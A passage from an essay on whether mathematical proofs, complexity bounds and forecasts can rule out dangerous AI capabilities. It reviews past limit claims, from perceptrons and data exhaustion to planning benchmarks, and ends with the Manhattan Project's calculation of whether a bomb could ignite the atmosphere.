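A limit on learning could be stronger than a limit on architecture, because it might cover every kind of model. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present such a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They conclude that nobody will build human-like or human-level AI by machine learning within the next few decades, and that systems which seem to come close are "decoys".

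They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of a situation s and something a person might do in it, drawn from a distribution D. The engineer wants a program A, no longer than some length K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. The engineer needs only a small probability of success, which may also shrink as n grows, subject to the same limit. The theorem states that no method can meet these requirements in polynomial time.

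The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody receives samples of inputs with a yes-or-no label and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. Deciding which is true is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for thousands of other problems that researchers believe have none. The argument then runs by contradiction:

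1. Suppose that a fast learning method M can solve the engineer's problem.
2. Run M on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance several times, and test each resulting program on fresh samples.
3. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If not, there is none.
4. M has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which should be impossible.

Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the second step is the weak point. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on other distributions. The proof shows only that no fast method learns every distribution, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

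Guerzhoy shows that the argument would also rule out things networks can already do. If one replaces human behaviour with the labelled photographs in ImageNet, every step of the mathematics stays the same. It would follow that no network can learn to classify those photographs, yet networks have done so since 2012. The argument would even imply that no network can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

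Networks succeed on photographs because photographs have structure and the network's design suits it. Human behaviour has structure too, as when someone's chess moves obey the rules of chess. To repair the proof, one would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. One could try to find hard cases within it, since people with pen and paper can run complicated algorithms whose results look random. But if the data include their written steps, Guerzhoy points out, the learning problem may become easy. Guerzhoy claims only that it remains an open question whether machine learning can produce human-like AI.

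The objection seems decisive, and results from language models support it. The theorem sets a very low bar, which van Rooij and colleagues say AI systems fail to meet. Writing text is one kind of human behaviour, and a model that guessed evenly among 100,000 possible tokens would have a loss of about 11.5, whereas the predicted loss for the large run is 1.86 with the original Chinchilla constants. The theorem concerns what happens as situations grow longer, so success at present lengths can't refute it outright. But that success does show that a developer shouldn't rely on the theorem to predict what a planned model will fail to learn.

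Even a sound proof would fail to rule out many dangers, because a system can find security flaws or design proteins without behaving like a person in general.

### Proven limits and educated guesses

A lower bound on a task is the least amount of work that any method needs to complete it. If a developer could prove one for a dangerous task, and show that the model and its user could never do that much work, the argument would hold regardless of the model's design, training data or learning algorithm.

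Sorting is a simple example of how such proofs work. A list of n different items can be in any of n! orders, and each comparison of two items has two possible results. Telling all the orders apart therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 8,530 for a thousand items. No future discovery can change that, but the proof covers only methods that work by comparing items. It doesn't apply to a program that sorts numbers by their digits without comparing them.

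Proofs that cover every method are rare, and the bounds they establish tend to be low. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discusses ten open problems that an internal OpenAI model has solved. The result he finds most exciting is a lower bound of order n² log log n for arithmetic circuits. The factor log log n is less than 5 even when n is a million, so even a result that excites specialists can raise the known minimum very little.

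For most tasks, people rely on the belief that no fast method exists because nobody has found one. The history of multiplication shows how far such a belief can be trusted. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do much better, and within a short time a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, had found one. To multiply 10a + b by 10c + d, the school method uses four smaller products. Karatsuba needed only three, ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), because

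ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd

Applying the trick repeatedly to long numbers reduces the work to about n^1.58 steps. Later methods reduced it to n log n, which many experts came to believe was the minimum. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer steps, as Aaronson described in an earlier post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The improvement has no practical importance, but anyone who had used n log n as a lower bound would have been wrong.

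Experts were too optimistic about how fast matrix multiplication could be. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations, and the best known upper bound on ω had fallen from 3 to about 2.37 over several decades. ω can't be less than 2, because the answer contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon explained the method and gave an explicit version. On November 24, OpenAI proved in a preprint that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the preprint.

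| Exponent | Status | Operations for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 10¹² |
| 2.37 | Best known before October 2026 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 9/4 | Proven minimum | 10⁹ |
| 2 | What many expected | 10⁸ |

A bound based on the best method known in September 2026 would have failed in October. A forecast that assumed ω = 2, the expected value, would have predicted a tenfold saving at this size that no one can ever achieve. A bounding calculation needs a result like the proof of the minimum. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the computer-checked version of that proof from scratch and confirmed it with two separate checkers.

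Matrix multiplication also accounts for most of the arithmetic in training, and the rule C ≈ 6ND assumes the schoolbook method. A faster method could do the same training with fewer operations, which would make a compute threshold outdated. But methods with low exponents tend to have such large constant factors that they save nothing at realistic sizes, and we can't tell from the exponent alone whether this method is an exception.

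The most serious case is cryptography, where security depends on the belief that certain problems are hard to solve. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The highest physical ceiling discussed earlier, for a 5-gigawatt site running for nine months, was about 5 × 10³² operations. Even if testing a key took one operation, the site could test only about one key in 700,000.

The physical ceiling firmly limits trial and error, but it doesn't apply to a method that exploits the mathematics of the cipher. Nobody has proved that no such method exists for the ciphers in common use.

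On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. A developer who had argued a year earlier that no model could weaken this cryptography, because experts had failed to do so for decades, would have been relying on a false belief.

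### Chaotic systems

Some predictions are impossible for lack of information, however much computation is available. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial measurement is off by δ₀ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after time t is about δ₀e^(λt). A forecast stays within a tolerable error Δ until roughly

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose errors double every two days and the first measurement is a thousand times more accurate than the forecast has to be. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the forecast is useful for about 20 days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would add only another 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements can't do better, because the missing digits aren't in the data. The limit resembles the data processing inequality in this respect.

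The limit on long-range prediction could support a narrow bound. A plan that depends on knowing the exact weather over a city three months ahead will fail, whoever makes it. But the limit applies to detailed predictions, not to averages, so a forecaster can still know that January will be colder than July. It also matters less to someone who can observe and adjust. A pilot can land in unpredictable gusts by continually correcting course. Few harmful plans depend on a single long-range prediction with no chance to adjust along the way.

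### Hard cases and easy ones

Most theorems in complexity theory concern the worst case. They show that any method must fail, or take too long, on at least some inputs, but an attacker doesn't have to solve those. No program can decide for every piece of software whether it contains a given kind of flaw, yet human hackers regularly find flaws. They look for software with flaws that are easy to find, and they need only one such flaw. Similarly, people make workable plans every day, even though planning is on Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems that a single pass can't solve in general.

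Similarly, some proofs show that every language model must answer some question wrongly, for example by using the fact that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that such errors can be very rare. A safety argument must show that the model will fail at the dangerous task itself, and a proof that it will fail on some question doesn't show that.

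If people can already do something harmful, the cases they deal with are within reach of a human brain, which also has computational limits. Neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second, so an hour of thought contains roughly a million sequential steps. A model with 100 layers runs through a million layers in sequence when it writes 10,000 tokens. The comparison is crude, since a layer and the firing of a neuron do very different amounts of work, but it gives no reason to think that a lack of sequential steps would keep the model below human ability.

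A complexity argument can rule out a harm that people can cause only if it identifies a resource that people have and the model lacks, and shows that the task can't be done without it. Complexity theory is better at ruling out tasks that people can't do either, such as guessing a random 128-bit key. Criminals rarely attempt such tasks and instead steal passwords and exploit programming errors. A proof that the model could never guess the key would not rule out either method.

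## Earlier claims about what neural networks could not do

Researchers have been claiming limits on what neural networks can do since the 1960s, so we can check how those claims held up. For each one, we should ask whether the mathematics was wrong or people applied it to systems it didn't cover.

### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed a version in which many small detectors each look at a few points of a black-and-white picture. The machine multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert called the largest number of points that any detector looks at the perceptron's order. They were interested in low orders because large detectors defeat the purpose of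 combining simple local information.

They proved that a perceptron needs order n to compute the parity of n points, that is, to tell whether the number of black points is odd. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Parity doesn't depend on where the black points are, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements of the points and still have a working machine.
2. The total now depends only on k, the number of black points. It is a polynomial in k, and its degree is at most the order.
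3. As k goes from 0 to n, the right answer changes n times, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times.
4. A polynomial of degree m can cross a given value at most m times, so the order must be at least n.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied machines that make a decision from a weighted sum of the outputs of detectors, each of which looks at some of the points in a picture. They showed that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one detector looks at every point, which means all 10,000 in a picture of 100 by 100 points. They also showed that, to tell whether the black points form a single connected shape, the number of points a detector must look at grows with the size of the picture.

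Both theorems are still true. A network with a hidden layer (units between the input and the output) can compute parity if unit j switches on when at least j points are black. The sum h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … is then 1 for an odd number of black points and 0 for an even number. Each hidden unit takes input from the whole picture, so this doesn't contradict the theorem.

Minsky and Papert knew that networks with several layers could compute such functions, but doubted that anyone could train them to do much. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they admitted that almost nothing was known about networks with hidden layers, but believed that these "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues trained hidden layers by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, and called this pessimism "misplaced". In the 1988 edition,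 Minsky and Papert still predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up. Developers now train every leading language model by gradient descent.

### Overfitting

Classical learning theory suggested that a network with far more parameters than training examples would memorise the examples and do badly on anything new. One standard result covers every model that a code fixed in advance can describe in b bits. With n independent training examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

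test error ≤ training error + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For an image classifier with 1.65 million parameters of 16 bits each, trained on 50,000 pictures, the square root is about 13.5. The theorem's upper bound on the network's error rate for new pictures is therefore 1,350%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues trained a network of this size on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network learned all of these labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. When trained on the true labels without the usual measures against overfitting, the same network classified about 86% of new pictures correctly. The formula gives the same guarantee in both cases because b, n and the training error are the same.

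Belkin and colleagues (2019) described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error often falls, then rises to a peak when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, and then falls again. The classical warning about overfitting was therefore right about models near the peak, which can fit the noise in the data only with an erratic function. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one.

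The theorem was correct in this case too. An upper limit of 1,350% on error is compatible with an actual error of 2%, but people had treated the high limit as a prediction of high error.

Later work made such limits informative for language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) restricted training so that the trained model could be compressed into a very short description, which makes b small however many parameters the model has. For a model the size of GPT-2's smallest version, they guaranteed a loss of at most about 12 bits per token on new text, compared with 15.6 for guessing evenly. This guarantee is loose, since the small run's model is about the same size and its predicted loss is equivalent to about 5 bits. It also limits only how badly a model can do, while ruling out a dangerous capability requires a limit on how well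 it can do.

### Limits on training that held

Some pessimism about training was correct. In 1994 Bengio, Simard and Frasconi showed why simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, have trouble learning connections between distant steps. To hold information steadily, such a network has to damp small disturbances. The training signal travels back through the same steps, so the network damps that as well. If each step keeps 90% of the signal, 0.003% is left after 100 steps. The finding held for these networks, but engineers got past the problem with new designs, first the LSTM, which gives the signal a path with little damping, and later the transformer, which connects distant tokens directly.

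Parity is another example. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to compute the parity of an unknown subset of n bits. Any two subsets give different answers on exactly half of all inputs, so the average gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, hardly depends on which subset is correct. The differences in gradient between subsets shrink roughly as 2^(−n/2), which is one part in 33,000 for 30 bits. In their experiments, networks learned the task with a few bits but made no progress with 30.

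The theorem limits only what gradient descent can learn directly from the examples, and a model may be able to solve the problem in another way. If the labels contain no errors, a student who knows linear algebra can find the subset from a few dozen examples, and so can a language model that writes a short program.

### Running out of text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast a limit on training data rather than on networks. They expected developers to use up high-quality language data before 2026 and low-quality data between 2030 and 2050. Epoch, the group behind the forecast, warned at the time that the conclusions relied on "unrealistic assumptions", including no major innovations in data efficiency.

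The forecast put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. The large run alone would use all of it, and Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than that, according to Fortune (2024).

Epoch AI explained in 2024 why its earlier estimate had been too low. The team had assumed that books, papers and similar sources made up about half of good training data. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. They also found that models could read the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the estimate by another 2 to 5. The new estimate was 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The new forecast gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock by some point between 2026 and 2032, with a central date of 2028. The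 largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would reach 300 trillion in about four years, consistent with that date.

In the revised paper, Villalobos and colleagues still argue that public human text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade". But they expect synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning to keep progress going, so the supply of human text no longer limits capabilities much.

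OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI training has exhausted all human data and the remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world has reached "peak data". Companies rarely publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't check directly, but a rough calculation suggests that text has not run out. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the revised stock, although developers who train smaller models for longer need more. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, so a shortage of text has not stopped progress there.

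This case relied on arithmetic rather than a theorem. The arithmetic was correct, but two of its inputs depended on what people knew in 2022 about using data.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it notices which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. The octopus manages small talk, but then the other speaker reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

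"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) reports that GPT-2 gave useless replies to a request for help during a bear attack and couldn't reliably add small numbers. Later models give sensible advice about bear attacks and are good at arithmetic.

This doesn't refute the main argument, which defines meaning as a link between words and what speakers intend to communicate. Philosophers can still deny that a model has any such link, however useful its answers are. But the practical prediction that a system trained on text would be helpless in new situations failed. The octopus had overheard only two people chatting, whereas a language model learns from trillions of tokens, which describe bears, sticks, weapons and much else about the world from many angles. Many current models also learn from pictures and rewards, so they don't fit the argument's premise that a system learns only from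 text. The practical question is the one that matters for safety, because a model can help somebody do harm whether or not it understands anything in Bender and Koller's sense.

### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that language models can't be reliable over long answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. Then

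P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

for an answer of n tokens. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

Like the earlier calculation for a 20-step task, the formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Suppose instead that a model which has gone wrong has a probability r, at each token, of noticing and getting back on track. The probability of being on track after n tokens is then

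r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − r − e)ⁿ

When the recovery rate r is 0, this is LeCun's formula. With an error rate of 0.1% and a recovery rate of only 1%, the probability of being correct levels off at 91%, however long the answer gets. Reasoning models check their work and go back, and developers have also reduced the error rate.

Long plans are a test because one wrong step usually ruins the whole plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps. If errors were independent and could not be corrected, even a 50% chance of writing a valid plan that long would require an error rate of about 0.04% per step.

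Errors still compound in some settings. In *SokoBench*, Monti and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Performance fell steadily once a solution needed more than 25 moves, and the researchers suspect this is because the models make errors they don't recover from. A single mistake may also ruin some harmful projects, such as a break-in that fails as soon as somebody notices it. But to turn LeCun's formula into a bound for such a project, a developer would need a lower limit on e for the planned model, and nobody knows how to derive one.

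### Planning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves. Their theoretical argument was that a model takes the same time to produce every token, however hard the question is, so it "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". The argument is reasonable for a single token, and the circuit-complexity results support it. In a footnote, they dismissed written reasoning as a change to the original prompt.

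The rest of their case came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems. In its Blocksworld problems, a model has to rearrange a few blocks into given stacks. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same problems but disguises the names of actions and objects. An ordinary planning program solves both versions equally easily, but language models did far worse on the disguised one. Kambhampati and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were retrieving plans similar to ones they had seen.

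Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within a week of its release (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). The table combines their results with newer ones from La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, 2025). For the models Valmeekam and colleagues tested, it shows the better result from two prompt styles where both are available.

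| Model, without outside tools | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model on Blocksworld in 2024 | 62.6% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | not reported | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not reported | 97.0% |

The improvement came with reasoning models, though o1-preview solved only 24% of a set of longer Blocksworld problems. On the four PlanBench tasks that La Malfa and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, which is odd because GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, averaged 77%. The settings or the grading may explain this better than a lack of ability. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers by comparing them with a reference solution, so it may have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference.

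Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none of their 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234 within its limits of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when all names were replaced by random strings.

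Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. It failed more often as the problems in that series grew, and solved about 58% of them overall.

Parts of the original claim have held up. Language models still can't guarantee that a plan is correct, and conventional planners need far less computation. Kambhampati and colleagues also recommended combining language models with outside checkers. When La Malfa and colleagues let GPT-5.4 translate Mystery Blocksworld problems for a conventional planner, its score rose from 33% to 100%. Combining models with other tools is good advice for engineers, but it weakens any bound based on what a model can do alone.

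Researchers can also keep citing negative results after newer models have replaced the ones tested. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) starts from the claim that language models plan poorly and supports it with results from 2023. The paper's own experiment is well designed. Renaming the actions and conditions in 40 Blocksworld problems lowered the success rate from 67.5% to 40%. But the experiment was run only on Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024.

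Newer models still have some weaknesses. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning about topology, the field that Minsky and Papert's connectedness problem comes from. GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy planning tasks and 18% of the hard ones, while people solved nearly 100% of the easy ones. These scores are for one model in September 2026, and they could rise quickly, as scores on PlanBench did.

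### The bounds side by side

The table lists these claims and the limits from earlier sections. "Believed" means people accepted a limit because nobody had found a way past it.

| Claim | Basis | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP are safe | Largest models of the time | Extrapolated | Overtaken by better algorithms |
| 10³⁰ FLOP or so is enough to imitate experts | Scaling laws | Extrapolated | Untested, and no limit on smaller runs |
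| 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for human-level learning | Computation in the brain | Extrapolated | Untested, and no limit on smaller runs |
| Training runs will reach at most about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | Power, chips, data and latency | Extrapolated | Too early to tell |
| Present chip technology has a maximum efficiency | Physics, with estimated constants | Derived | Holds so far |
| Loss follows a fitted curve | Smaller runs | Extrapolated | Held for GPT-4, shifts with a new recipe |
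| Loss can't fall below the entropy of the text | Information theory | Proven | Holds, but nobody knows the entropy |
| AI agents score 66% on hacking challenges by January 2026 | Earlier models | Extrapolated | Exceeded in 2025 |
| 98% of models stay below a given score | Thousands of open models | Extrapolated | Mostly held, failed for mathematics |
| A small test predicts the worst reply to many requests | Extreme value theory | Extrapolated | Too low about a third of the time |
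| Later gains are worth at most 20 times the pretraining compute | Known techniques | Extrapolated | Some techniques exceed it |
| Reinforcement learning adds no new abilities | Repeated sampling | Extrapolated | Disputed, with several counterexamples |
| Weights hold no more than their size in bits | Counting | Proven | Holds, but leaves ample room |
| A pass-or-fail reward teaches at most one bit | Information theory | Proven for policy gradients | Holds, but a few bits can change a lot |
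| A model can't know a secret its data don't reflect | Information theory | Proven | Holds, but is hard to apply to nature |
| Filtered models lack the filtered knowledge | Experiments | Extrapolated | Held in some tests, cheap to undo |
| One pass can't solve problems outside TC⁰ | Circuit complexity | Proven | Holds, but written steps avoid it |
| One attention layer can't combine facts from a long list | Communication limits | Proven | Holds, but more layers avoid it |
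| Agents fail at tasks that take n³ operations | Operation count | Miscounted | Wrong |
| Machine learning can't produce human-like behaviour | Intractability theorem | Flawed proof | Unsupported |
| Multiplication takes at least n log n steps | Decades of attempts | Believed | Refuted in 2026 |
| Matrix multiplication takes at least about n^2.25 steps | Mathematical proof | Proven | Holds |
| Nobody can weaken widely used cryptography | Decades of attempts | Believed | Failed for some algorithms in 2026 |
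| Detailed forecasts of chaotic systems have a time limit | Growth of errors | Derived | Holds |
| Low-order perceptrons can't compute parity or connectedness | Algebra | Proven | Holds |
| Multilayer networks can do little more | Judgement | Extrapolated | Wrong |
| Oversized networks overfit | Loose limits on error | Extrapolated | Wrong for many large networks |
| Simple recurrent networks lose distant connections | Analysis of gradients | Proven | Holds, but new designs avoid it |
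| Gradient descent can't learn large hidden parities | Analysis of gradients | Proven | Holds, but a program can find them |
| Good text runs out before 2026 | Trends and estimated stock | Extrapolated | Stock was about 30 times larger |
| Training on text alone leaves a model helpless in new situations | Thought experiment | Argued | Wrong in practice |
| Long answers almost always go wrong | Independent, permanent errors | Proven under that assumption | Assumption fails for many tasks |
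| Language models can't plan | PlanBench, constant time per token | Extrapolated | Wrong for reasoning models |

### What the record supports

The proven limits all still hold for the systems they describe. People got around many of them by changing the system, for example by adding a hidden layer or letting the model write down intermediate steps or run a program. A developer who relies on a proof therefore has to show that nobody will make such a change to the planned model.

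Predictions based on trends and long-standing beliefs have a mixed record. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss was accurate. The planning claim failed when developers began to train models in a new way, and the text forecast failed when they learned to use data better. Both relied on evidence from the methods used at the time.

This record probably makes claims about limits look less reliable than they are, since people remember *Perceptrons* for what it got wrong. Limits that hold tend to become routine engineering knowledge, and few people count vanishing training signals, for example, as a successful prediction. Researchers also like to build tests that current models just fail, which are the tests the next models are most likely to pass. An ability far beyond current models might be safer to rule out for a few years than the history of PlanBench suggests.

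Many of the failed claims were also much broader than the claims a developer needs to make. Minsky and Papert were pessimistic about multilayer networks in general, and their pessimism was a decent guide to what people could train in the 1970s. A bound on one planned model only has to hold for as long as somebody can use that model. Optimists were wrong too. Around 1960, Rosenblatt and the *New York Times* expected that neural networks would soon see, reproduce and play chess better than people.

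The record is also biased in the other direction, because recent claims have had less time to fail. A claim that something is impossible can fail however long it has stood, and some of the recent limits that still stand will probably do so. Given these biases, and because the cases were chosen largely for being well known, the share of failures in the table is not a usable estimate of the chance that a new bound will fail.

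## Calculations that bound the probability of catastrophe

A developer who can't rule out a dangerous ability may still hope to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Physicists have faced a similar problem with nuclear bombs and particle colliders, where a trial run could itself have caused the catastrophe.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the heat of the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two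 men concluded that they needed further experiments. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton treated the danger as a main argument for giving the bomb's designers a separate laboratory.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. Fusion can spread only if hot air gains energy from it faster than it loses energy. They compared the two rates at each temperature and called the ratio the safety factor:

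safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

The reaction dies out as long as this ratio stays above 1. The gain for each nitrogen nucleus is

G = ½ N⟨σv⟩Q

- N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹.
- σ is the fusion cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, and v is the speed at which they approach. The brackets stand for an average over collisions at a given temperature.
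- Q is the energy released by one reaction, and the ½ divides it between the two nuclei.

Nobody had measured σ, so they used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, as if every collision caused fusion. They took Q to be 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and assumed that all of it stayed in place to heat the air. They made these choices to exaggerate the danger.

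Physicists also measure very high temperatures in MeV, and 10 MeV is about 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, the formula puts the energy gain at about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus. The loss comes mainly from X-rays, which electrons emit when nuclei deflect them. The X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The loss was greater than the gain at every temperature, but the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. No bomb of the time could heat enough air to that point. By the report's figures, doing so would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the first atomic bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

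Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still admitted a remote chance that the air could keep burning in some more complicated way, and they wanted better experimental data. Wiescher and Langanke report that an accelerator built at Oak Ridge in the early 1950s provided that data, which showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

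### What the physicists knew before the first test

The United States carried out Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. LA-602 is dated a year later, which has led some people to think that nobody did the calculation before the test. Jason Matheny gave this account when he directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which reprinted it.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, remembered the episode differently in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He had worked on the problem in 1942 and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and Konopinski later did much better calculations. By Bethe's account, the answer was absolutely clear before Trinity.

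Bethe was speaking almost half a century later, but the project's official historian, David Hawkins, gave a similar account in 1947. According to Hawkins, the work was done early in the project and showed that at 3 MeV the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was 100 times the calculated starting temperature of a fusion bomb, and even further above that of a fission bomb. The physicists had therefore done the essential calculation before the test, and the 1946 report contains a version of it. In 1945 they did not have any measurement of the cross section.

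Accounts also differ on the figure of three in a million, which comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. According to the passage, which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan instead gives the figure as an estimate of slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller than the limit in Buck's article.

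Even Buck's version is doubtful. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) points out that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much came from an interview.

The surviving calculations don't contain a probability. A safety factor of 60 is a ratio of two energies, and turning it into a probability requires a judgement about how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and decades later he called it "simply impossible".

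### A reaction left out

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got about 15. Newspaper reports from that April, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, gave similar figures of 4 to 6 megatons expected and about 14 observed.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as inert. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7:

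⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The ³H (tritium) fueled more fusion, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the bomb's uranium. Fallout from the test sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

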